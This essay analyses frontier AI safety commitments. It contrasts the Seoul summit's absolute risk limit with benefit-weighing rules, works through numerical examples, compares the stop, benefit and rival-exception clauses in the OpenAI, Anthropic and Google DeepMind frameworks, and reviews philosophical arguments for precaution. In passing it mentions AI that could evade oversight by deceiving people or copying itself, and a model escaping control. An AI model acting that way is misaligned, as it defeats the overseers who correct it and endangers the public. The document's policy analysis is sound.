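# Absolute Risk Limits and Benefit Weighing in Frontier AI Safety Commitments

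## The Seoul promise and the two rules for deciding

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI systems about how they will handle those systems' most serious dangers. Some set a limit on risk above which the company will not build or release a model, however much good it might do. Under others, the company goes ahead if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risk. The two approaches probably agree on most models, but they give different answers for a model that is both dangerous and very useful, which is the case people worry about.

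Twenty companies have agreed to a limit of the first kind in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The signatories defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that an earlier version of this definition referred to "today's most advanced models". Without the word "today's", the standard for frontier AI rises as models improve, and the commitments apply to the models that meet it at the time.

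Catastrophic risk is the chance of the most severe harms from AI, such as mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. The companies used a looser phrase, "severe risks", and did not define it. Governments were slightly more specific the next day, when 27 nations and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records their two examples: AI that meaningfully helps non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and AI that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself.

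### Who signed, and what they signed

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first sixteen signatories. They included the best-known American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The others were IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Each company promised to publish, by the next summit in France in early 2025, a safety framework explaining how it would carry out the commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve such frameworks in December 2025, so eight of the twenty signatories had missed the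 deadline by most of a year.

The commitments are voluntary, and the signatories set no penalty for breaking them. California has since added some legal force by requiring large developers to publish frameworks and allowing fines of up to $1 million for those that violate their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Newer voluntary pledges have a different emphasis. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the one that six developers signed in Washington in September 2026 as a plan for internal controls and independent audits.

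The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, has eight numbered paragraphs, two of which set the limit. Paragraph II commits each company to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". An intolerable-risk threshold is a level of risk, set in advance, above which a developer says a model may not be developed or deployed. The company must explain how it arrived at its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models are to the thresholds.

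The three sentences of Paragraph IV differ in strength. In the first, companies promise to set out the processes they "intend to follow" if a model's risk meets or exceeds the threshold. The second adds that these processes will let work continue only if the companies "assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. The companies commit directly to an outcome only in the third sentence, where they undertake, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation would bring the risk below the threshold.

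People at the summit took the promise to be firm. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed a commitment to "halt" models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, spoke of "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* omitted those last three words from her remark, which made the line unconditional. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, understated the promise when she described thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models", since it covers development as well as release.

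### What is absolute and what is open

Paragraphs II and IV contain no exception for benefits. If no mitigation can bring a model below the company's threshold, the company is still bound by its promise, even if the model might cure diseases. The promise is therefore an absolute limit, commonly called a red line, which is a threshold that no amount of benefit can override. The text also has no escape clause, which is wording that lets a developer relax a commitment if rivals do not follow a similar one.

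The omission looks deliberate, because the same document weighs benefits elsewhere. Paragraph VII, on transparency, lets companies withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosure would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The drafters therefore had a balancing test available but did not apply it to catastrophic risk. This is an inference from wording, though, and nobody has to read a voluntary declaration the way a court reads a statute.

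The Seoul commitments still let each company set its own thresholds. Companies should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but no outsider has to approve the result, so two signatories could choose limits a thousandfold apart and both comply. Each company also judges whether its mitigations are adequate and whether the residual risk falls below the threshold, so even a strict threshold depends on the developer's estimate of its own product's risk.

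The phrase "in the extreme" seems best read as marking the last in a series of responses, in which a company first adds safeguards, then adds more, and stops if none suffice. This reading fits the preceding sentence of the promise, which already blocks further work after any breach that safeguards have not fixed. But the phrase can also be read as a condition, so that the duty to stop arises only in extreme cases. The British press release's paraphrase, "in the most extreme circumstances", is closer to this looser reading. A company that adopted it could say that an ordinary breach is not extreme enough to require stopping.

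The preamble gives companies the most room to change their limits. It says that the signatories' approaches to everything in paragraphs I to VIII "may evolve in the future", provided that they announce the changes and give reasons. A company may therefore raise its threshold if it meets those two conditions. Companies routinely revise their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. The count alone does not show whether the policy grew stricter or looser, and there are good reasons to revise a rule about a technology this new. But it does mean that "absolute" describes only how the limit treats benefits on the day a company applies it, since the company may later change the limit.

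### The two rules, written out

A little notation makes the disagreement exact. Let *p* be the probability that developing or deploying a model leads to catastrophe, given the safeguards that will be in place. Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the highest such probability the developer will accept. The absolute limit permits a model only if

*p* ≤ τ.

Read literally, paragraph IV is slightly stricter, since a risk that meets the threshold counts as a breach even if it does not exceed it. This difference does not affect the analysis below.

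For the other rule, let *L* be the loss if catastrophe happens and *B* the expected benefit of going ahead instead of holding back, both in the same unit. The expected loss is the probability of catastrophe times its size, *p* × *L*. The benefit test, also called a compensatory rule because gains can compensate for risk, permits a model only if

*B* > *p* × *L*.

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the break-even probability, *B*/*L*, the chance of catastrophe at which expected loss equals expected benefit. Under this rule, the gamble is worth taking exactly when the chance of catastrophe is below *B*/*L*. Each model has its own break-even probability, but τ is the same for all models.

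Suppose τ is 1 in 1,000 and a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. Model X is fairly safe but not very useful. Model Y is four times as risky and far more useful. The results below assume that each rule is the only test.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, *p* | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Expected benefit, *B* | 3 | 50 |
| Expected loss, *p* × *L* | 5 | 20 |
| Break-even probability, *B*/*L* | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
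| Absolute limit (*p* ≤ 0.001) | permits | forbids |
| Benefit test (*B* > *p* × *L*) | forbids | permits |

The two rules give opposite results for both models. The limit allows a developer to release X, which on these figures would leave the world 2 units worse off in expectation, and forbids releasing Y, which would leave the world 30 units better off. The benefit test forbids releasing X and allows releasing Y, despite Y's 1-in-500 chance of catastrophe. The limit would still forbid Y if its benefit were raised to 5,000.

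With τ at 0.001 and *L* at 10,000, the largest expected loss the limit allows is 10 units. The two rules agree on every possible *p*, apart from the exact boundary, only for a model whose benefit is also 10. Read as a cost-benefit judgement, the limit therefore implies that every model has a benefit of 10 units, which is too high for X and much too low for Y. A defender of limits will answer that nobody knows *B* or *L* well enough for the comparison to mean much, and that the point of the limit is to avoid needing them.

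A limit with exceptions falls between the two rules. It holds in ordinary cases but may be exceeded under stated, exceptional conditions. Y would fail this rule too unless it met a condition that the developer had written down beforehand, such as being needed to stop a disaster already under way. Lexical priority is stricter than an absolute limit. It ranks one aim so far above another that no gain in the second makes up for any loss in the first. If avoiding catastrophe had strict priority of this kind, the rule would always favour the option with the lower *p*. An absolute limit with τ above zero is milder, because a developer may trade risk for benefit freely below τ.

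Real commitments are much less precise than these formulas. Under the benefit test in Google's 2018 AI principles, which Koessler and colleagues quote, the company would "proceed only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks" if there was a material risk of harm. "Substantially" suggests that *B* must exceed *p* × *L* by some multiple, but Google did not say which. Google signed the Seoul limit six years later. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks expressed the risk a company would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, Magic and xAI had quantified the harm but not how likely it would have to be. For now τ is an idealisation that helps show how a limit works, but it does not appear in the documents that are supposed to set one.

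Other industries do publish such numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For accidents that kill a thousand people, accepted yearly probabilities range from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on industry and country. The example's limit of 1 in 1,000, chosen to keep the sums easy, is extremely lax by comparison.

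Benefits can also enter when somebody chooses τ. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators can allow for greater benefits by setting a looser threshold. Maritime regulators have done roughly this, using aviation data to work out how much benefit should offset one expected death. Paragraph II requires companies to explain their thresholds but leaves them free to choose their reasons. A developer could therefore weigh benefits once, when it fixes τ, and never again. The limit would still be absolute in the sense used here, because no particular model's benefits could justify exceeding it. But if the developer reconsiders τ whenever a valuable model would exceed it, for example by raising it from 0.001 to 0.002 in the month that Y finishes training, it is weighing benefits case by case and the limit is no longer absolute.

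### A limit on what, exactly?

A note at the end of the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds using a model's capabilities, an estimate of its risk, the safeguards in place, the setting where people will use it, or any other factor relevant to the risk. The same model can therefore be acceptable under one kind of threshold and unacceptable under another.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, that triggers required safeguards. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. When a model crosses one, the developer must ordinarily add protections, such as stronger security against theft of the model or filters that block dangerous requests, and must stop only if these protections fall short. A limit on residual risk applies to the danger that remains after the protections are added.

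A third model, again with invented figures, can guide a novice through making a pathogen and would carry a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe if released without safeguards. The developer's safeguards remove 95 per cent of that risk, leaving 0.0005, which is half of τ, so the model passes. A flat ban on models with that ability would stop it regardless of its safeguards. Koessler and colleagues stress that risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how able they are, and how well society has prepared, so a model below the capability threshold might still carry more risk than τ allows.

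The Seoul promise limits residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. The phrases "unless adequately mitigated" in paragraph II and "residual risks" in paragraph IV leave little doubt about this, even though the closing note lets a company use capabilities as its measure. Much of the discussion of red lines since then has confused limits on residual risk with limits on capabilities. People who say that a company "crossed its red line" may mean only that a model became able to do something alarming, but under the Seoul text, work on safeguards begins at that point.

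Evaluators can test with some confidence what a model is able to do, but ability is only a rough guide to danger. Residual risk is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it well, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the developer making the estimate usually wants to ship the product. The result in the example depends on the estimate that safeguards stop 95 per cent of the risk. If they stop only 85 per cent, the residual risk is 0.0015 and the model is over the limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that hard risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They advise using risk thresholds mainly to work out where to set capability thresholds, and letting them inform decisions but not settle them until the estimates improve. This is a weaker role than thresholds have in paragraph IV.

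A developer may also measure marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other developers' models already impose. Suppose rival systems would have given the same attackers the same help in three cases out of four. Model Y then adds only 0.0005 to the risk, and it meets a limit that it would exceed if its developer counted the full 0.002. Paragraph II refers to risks "posed by a model or system", which fits either way of counting.

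## What company frameworks say about stopping, benefits and exceptions

The Seoul signatories promised frameworks that would implement the limit, but the best-known frameworks are mostly looser than that promise. Anthropic decides whether to go ahead by asking if the benefits of its models justify their risks. OpenAI has kept a duty to stop, but it may lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. Google DeepMind will withhold a model whose risk it judges unacceptable, but it does not promise to stop development.

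Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was still in use on 1 September 2026, when the company's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the framework's top level for cyber capability for the first time. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets Californian and European law.

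| | Duty to stop? | Trigger | May benefits count? | May rivals' conduct relax it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Yes, both development and deployment | Risk that no mitigation brings below the company's threshold | No | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Only a duty to delay, in two situations | A model that can automate AI research, when Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its competitors are careful | Yes, in general | Yes |
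| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | "Critical" capability for development; "High" capability without sufficient safeguards for deployment | Not in the rule itself | Yes, on three conditions |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Deployment only | Residual risk above "acceptable" levels | Not in the rule itself | Not in the rule itself |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Mainly external release | Residual risk judged unacceptable in a model with a listed capability | Yes, in places | Yes, as one factor in judging risk |

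### When a company must stop

The company commitment closest to the Seoul limit came five months before the summit, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The framework required staff to score each model as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and would develop further only those that scored high or below. If a model was still critical with its safeguards in place, all work on it had to stop except work to make it safer. The rule had no exception for benefits or for rivals.

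These levels described what a model could do and included no probability of catastrophe. A model rated critical in cybersecurity, for example, could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects without human help. But the rule used the score taken after safeguards, so it worked much like a limit on residual risk. If the safeguards reliably stopped users from using the ability, the score fell and work could continue.

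OpenAI dropped the second score in April 2025 and called repeating capability tests on a safeguarded model flawed. The criticism was reasonable, because a repeat test shows whether the model still gives dangerous help but misses the effect of monitoring that catches an attacker after the model has answered, or of limiting access to people the company trusts. The new standard is vaguer, though. When a model reaches a High capability threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying it. At a Critical threshold, it needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not quantify "sufficiently".

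OpenAI also changed its thresholds, making Critical easier to reach in cybersecurity and harder to reach in biology. In cybersecurity, a model now counts as Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, rather than in all software projects. In biology, a model that enabled anyone to create a known biological threat would have been Critical in 2023. The 2025 definition drops that test and covers dangerous new threats and fully automated production. The company removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through its usage policies.

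One explicit instruction to stop remains. For each of its three Critical thresholds (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once the company has specified those safeguards and controls, even if nobody has tested them. The general rule then applies, so development could resume only with safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. The strength of the duty depends on who judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and how they judge it.

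OpenAI's own staff make these judgments. The company's leadership appoints a Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". This phrase probably only assigns responsibility for the decision. But leadership may reject the group's advice, and the document sets no limit on the residual risk leadership may accept. The board can reverse a decision, as it could under the 2023 version.

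OpenAI's governance framework has a simpler rule. If residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company does not deploy the model unless it adds measures that sufficiently minimize the risk. The framework also covers much smaller disasters, starting at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI wrote it partly to satisfy the EU Code of Practice, an official text that asks developers for risk acceptance criteria. The framework's criteria are three tiers of capability each for cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, together with "appropriate safety margins". It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The framework does not say which tier would make a model unacceptable, so an outsider cannot tell in advance when the rule would apply. It does require the company to record why it found the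 risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undo that judgement.

Google DeepMind's commitment is narrower than the Seoul promise because it places almost no limits on development. The company lists Critical Capability Levels, abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards, such as giving poorly funded groups real help with a biological attack. A model that reaches one needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and Google may release the model externally only after an internal governance body agrees. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind states that this check is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that can speed up AI research, the check also covers high-risk uses inside the company, but not further development.

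Further development depends on security instead. Google must protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards. Google recommends a security level for each capability but may accept a lower one if it judges the protection adequate. Under this framework, a company could therefore keep training a bioweapon-capable model that it could never make safe to release, as long as it guarded the weights, which is hard to reconcile with a promise "not to develop or deploy".

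Anthropic has changed its position the most. Version 1.0 of its policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training larger models, or delay deploying them, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Version 2.0 added what Anthropic calls "a more flexible and nuanced approach" but, according to the policy's changelog, kept "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That commitment lasted through version 2.2. In the introduction to the current policy, Anthropic describes the old commitment as a duty to make its own models acceptably safe in absolute terms, whatever its competitors did.

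This describes the old main rule accurately but leaves out its exceptions. Version 1.0 allowed for a substantial loosening of its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

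Version 3.0 removed the general duty in February 2026 for competitive reasons. The unconditional promises Anthropic still makes concern safeguards. For models that could help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, the company "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the weights. It expects these protections to keep the risk down, but it does not guarantee that they will or promise to withdraw a model if they fail. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but this does not oblige it to pause.

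Four more Seoul signatories published frameworks in 2025, and their wording on stopping varied widely. Microsoft made the plainest commitment, to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack if it could not mitigate the risk. Amazon promised only not to deploy models that exceeded its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. xAI tied deployment to test results, for instance that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous biological and chemical questions it should refuse. Such a score is easy to check, but meeting it would not necessarily keep catastrophic risk low, since a determined attacker needs only a few answers.

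### Where benefits count

Anthropic gives benefits the largest role. It says its policy describes, among other things, how it aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" from the world's point of view. It weighs benefits against risks in Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers the company has considered, the evidence about what its models can do, and the safeguards in place. The report then assesses the remaining risk and ends with what the policy calls a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic must "explain whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits justify the risks.

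The relevant benefits are those to the world, so Anthropic's own revenue should not count for its own sake. Anthropic can otherwise weigh benefits against risks as it chooses. It need not put them in a common unit, say how far the benefits must exceed the risks, or allow for its own likely bias towards a favourable answer. If Anthropic built Model Y from the earlier example, it could call the risk justified because the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss, and the 1-in-500 chance of catastrophe would not by itself rule that out.

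Anthropic must produce an explanation, but its policy does not specify what happens if the explanation is unfavourable. The company presumably would not publish a finding that its models' risks are unjustified and then carry on as before, but the policy does not oblige it to stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" about the risk assessment and any resulting plans for development or deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, ordinarily learn of the decision afterwards.

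The timing of publication weakens the test further. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, and each report covers models already in public use on a given date. It may therefore publish the case for a model's benefits months after release. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require a fresh weighing of benefits. For models used inside the company between reports, Anthropic must discuss in the next report whether the earlier decision still looks reasonable. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions on the basis of risk assessments, so somebody should have considered the matter in time, though the public sees the reasoning late.

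Google DeepMind uses benefits more selectively. Its clearest benefit test concerns releasing a model's weights openly, so that anybody can download and alter it. Google may treat its security condition as met if it assesses that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The company's 2018 principles used the stronger phrase "substantially outweigh". This clause excuses Google only from protecting the weights, and it must still find the residual risk from releasing the model acceptable. That should be hard to do for an open model, since Google points out that releasing weights may let people remove the safeguards.

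Google also considers benefits when deciding how much protection a dangerous ability needs. In cybersecurity, it argues that stronger protection, with its "costs to innovation", is probably not warranted, because defenders can use AI too and society can adapt after a theft. By contrast, it recommends exceptional security for models that could fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, even if this substantially hinders innovation, although it adds that the whole field would have to do the same. Setting protection levels this way resembles weighing benefits once, when a developer chooses τ. But Google also says that mitigations should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation", which allows some weighing in each decision.

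OpenAI praises the benefits of AI in the introduction to its Preparedness Framework but does not include them among the factors that the Safety Advisory Group considers. Those factors are how capable the model is, how the harm could come about, how well the safeguards work, and what risk other companies' models already pose. The group should also try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", provided that they still reduce the danger. This favours the least disruptive adequate safeguard but does not permit an inadequate one. A strict reader would conclude that even a cure for cancer could not excuse a model that failed the test. However, the standard of "sufficiently minimize" is loose, and people who expect great benefits may be more easily satisfied that a model meets it.

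Meta's 2025 framework included both a duty to stop and a general statement that the company would consider benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release advanced AI. It is unclear how the two fit together. Most likely, benefits matter only for models below the level at which Meta would stop.

### What a rival's conduct can change

All three leading developers set at least some of their capability thresholds without comparing their models with rivals' current models. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Google measures misuse against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that had only the best models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a company could compare its new model with one a competitor released last month and always conclude that it had added no danger. Under the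 current rules, a model can count as dangerous even if five others are equally dangerous. The companies consider rivals at the next step, when they decide how much protection is enough.

OpenAI has the most explicit escape clause. Another developer might release a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only on three conditions:

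- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment;
- its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

The first condition is a test of marginal risk, like the one that brought Model Y under its limit. The more dangerous the rival's model, the less risk OpenAI's would add, and the more the clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards. The other two conditions limit this by barring OpenAI from relaxing them in secret or lowering them to its rival's level. But if the rival's safeguards are very weak, OpenAI's could end up only slightly stronger. The clause refers to adjusting safeguards and does not mention the halt on Critical development. Since the halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, a lower standard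 could presumably end it sooner.

OpenAI can take rivals into account even without the clause, because its advisory group considers the risk from their models, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards suffice. The framework does not attach the three conditions to that judgement, so a company reluctant to announce a formal adjustment could consider rivals' models there instead.

Google DeepMind accounts for competitors in its risk estimate rather than in a separate exception clause. If similar models from other companies are publicly available with few protections, it reasons that the marginal risk added by its own release "is likely low". It applies this reasoning to misuse, but does not include other companies' models among the factors it lists for releasing models that can accelerate AI research. That omission makes sense if the concern is that Google's own system will escape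 control. On security, Google may accept protections that match those other companies apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI's clause would require better ones. Google also does not require itself to announce that a competitor's conduct affected its decision.

Anthropic allows the same reasoning but adds disclosure requirements. It defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Its reports must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk others already impose. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly by its low marginal risk, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and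 analyse the benefits of continuing. In that case it must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is the only case in which the policy requires their consent to go ahead, and it gives each of them a veto. The wording leaves a gap because Anthropic must give an explanation when it relies "partly" on marginal risk but needs approval only when the role is major. The policy does not say who decides whether a role is major. In practice, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would probably decide first.

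Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains three commitments linked to competitors. Two can require the company to delay development and deployment, and both apply only to models the policy calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has dramatically accelerated progress, roughly to double its earlier rate. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that progress must actually have sped up, so steady or slowing progress would not meet the second condition even if it would have been far slower without AI. A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon but could not automate research triggers neither delay commitment.

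The first commitment applies when Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as long as necessary to get one. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The commitment has no exception for benefits, so in this one situation Anthropic has something close to the old limit.

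The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that its risks are contained. Anthropic must then delay until, as far as it can tell, its overall efforts to reduce risk match or exceed those of these competitors. The third covers individual safety measures. If a competitor adopts a significantly better one that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not have to delay.

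Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The first duty to delay does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the second does not apply because not every competitor is careful. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix leaves out, but it does not commit to doing so. A close race with a careless competitor may well be the most likely setting for such a model, and it is the one Anthropic had in mind when it gave up the general duty. Anthropic also concedes that in many cases it will not know enough about its competitors to tell whether a scenario applies, and companies are rarely open about unreleased models. Since both duties require clear or strong evidence before they begin, Anthropic will usually have no duty to delay when it lacks this information.

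### Which kind of rule each company has

As written, OpenAI's 2023 framework was an absolute limit. It set a risk level in advance, covered both development and deployment, and made no allowance for benefits or rivals. Microsoft's 2025 promise to pause also looks like an absolute limit, though the phrase "sufficiently mitigate" does not specify the risk level. OpenAI's governance framework is also written as an absolute limit, but it applies only to deployment, and outsiders cannot identify the acceptable level.

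OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework is a limit with exceptions. Its requirements to halt and to apply safeguards ordinarily hold, but OpenAI may relax the safeguards under conditions it stated in advance. These conditions include a competitor releasing a powerful model with weak safeguards, which is plausible enough that the exception may not be rare. Versions 1.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were also limits with exceptions, since each combined a general duty to stop with stated grounds for not stopping.

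Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy uses a benefit test. It requires the company to explain how it weighs benefits against risks but does not expressly bind it to the result. The policy does set a risk limit for when Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model. When all its competitors are careful, Anthropic must do at least as well as they do, so the strictness of this standard depends on them.

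Google DeepMind's framework is the hardest to classify. Its refusal to release models with unacceptable residual risk is formally a limit, but what counts as acceptable depends partly on other companies' models and on proportionality, and one clause allows benefits to replace security entirely. The framework is probably best described as a limit on release that includes a benefit test in some parts. Meta's 2025 text was a simpler mix of a firm stop for the worst cases and a general intention to weigh benefits. Amazon and xAI limited deployment but made no comparable promise about development, so their wording was further from the Seoul commitments than Microsoft's or Meta's on whether to build a dangerous model at all.

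## The case for limits that no benefit can override

None of the three leading developers now commits to a limit that covers both development and release and applies regardless of benefits or what rivals do. Supporters of absolute limits think every frontier developer should. They argue that nobody could undo a catastrophe, that the people at risk have not agreed to that risk, that developers are poor judges of how much good their own products will do, and that if a limit is negotiable, people will try to negotiate it. The first two arguments are meant to show that catastrophe is a special kind of loss. The last two could also persuade someone who thinks a large enough benefit would justify the risk in principle but doubts that companies would judge honestly whether a benefit was that large.

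### Nobody could undo the loss

Most safety policy depends on learning from accidents. After an air crash, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because there would be no chance to learn from an error. He uses the term for threats of extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, which could include a lasting loss of control to AI.

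The other premise is that stopping sacrifices less than it seems to, because most of the benefits would still come later. If a developer shelves a dangerous model that would have found a new medicine, a safer model may find it five years later. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological progress by more than ten million years. Patients who die in the meantime never get the medicine, so this premise is least convincing to people who care mainly about those alive today.

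In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom recommends a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He supports it with a deliberately cautious estimate. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for the next billion years, there would be about 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation.

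Bostrom applies maxipok only to decisions made impartially for everyone's good, and even there he calls it a rule of thumb at best. It also only partly supports an absolute limit. He ranks catastrophe first because *L* is so large that the break-even probability, *B*/*L*, is minute, so a large enough benefit could still change the answer. Maxipok also concerns the total risk to humanity, while a developer's limit caps the risk from one model. If a model had a 1-in-500 chance of causing catastrophe but would prevent pandemics that posed a greater risk of catastrophe, maxipok would support releasing it, while a limit of 1 in 1,000 would forbid it.

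In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) distinguishes two reasons for caring about permanence. One is option value, the value of keeping choices open while the future is uncertain. The other is that some losses are different in kind from ordinary ones, or even unique. A big enough benefit can outweigh option value, so option value can justify waiting but not an absolute limit. An absolute limit needs the stronger idea that no benefit is comparable to humanity's future.

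### Planning for the worst case

Bostrom's argument requires at least rough probability estimates, and some supporters of precaution think nobody has them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, examines situations where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each is. He asks whether the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and sees no basis for an answer. A developer in that position cannot compare *p* with τ or with *B*/*L*.

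The maximin rule favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it can be applied without probabilities. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea how likely each result is would be wise to choose B.

John Rawls, who made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it reasonable only in unusual circumstances. Gardiner later built a precautionary principle for regulators on Rawls's three conditions:

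- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the chooser cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin would secure;
- the rejected options have outcomes that "one can hardly accept".

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that regulators need not guard against every disaster somebody can imagine.

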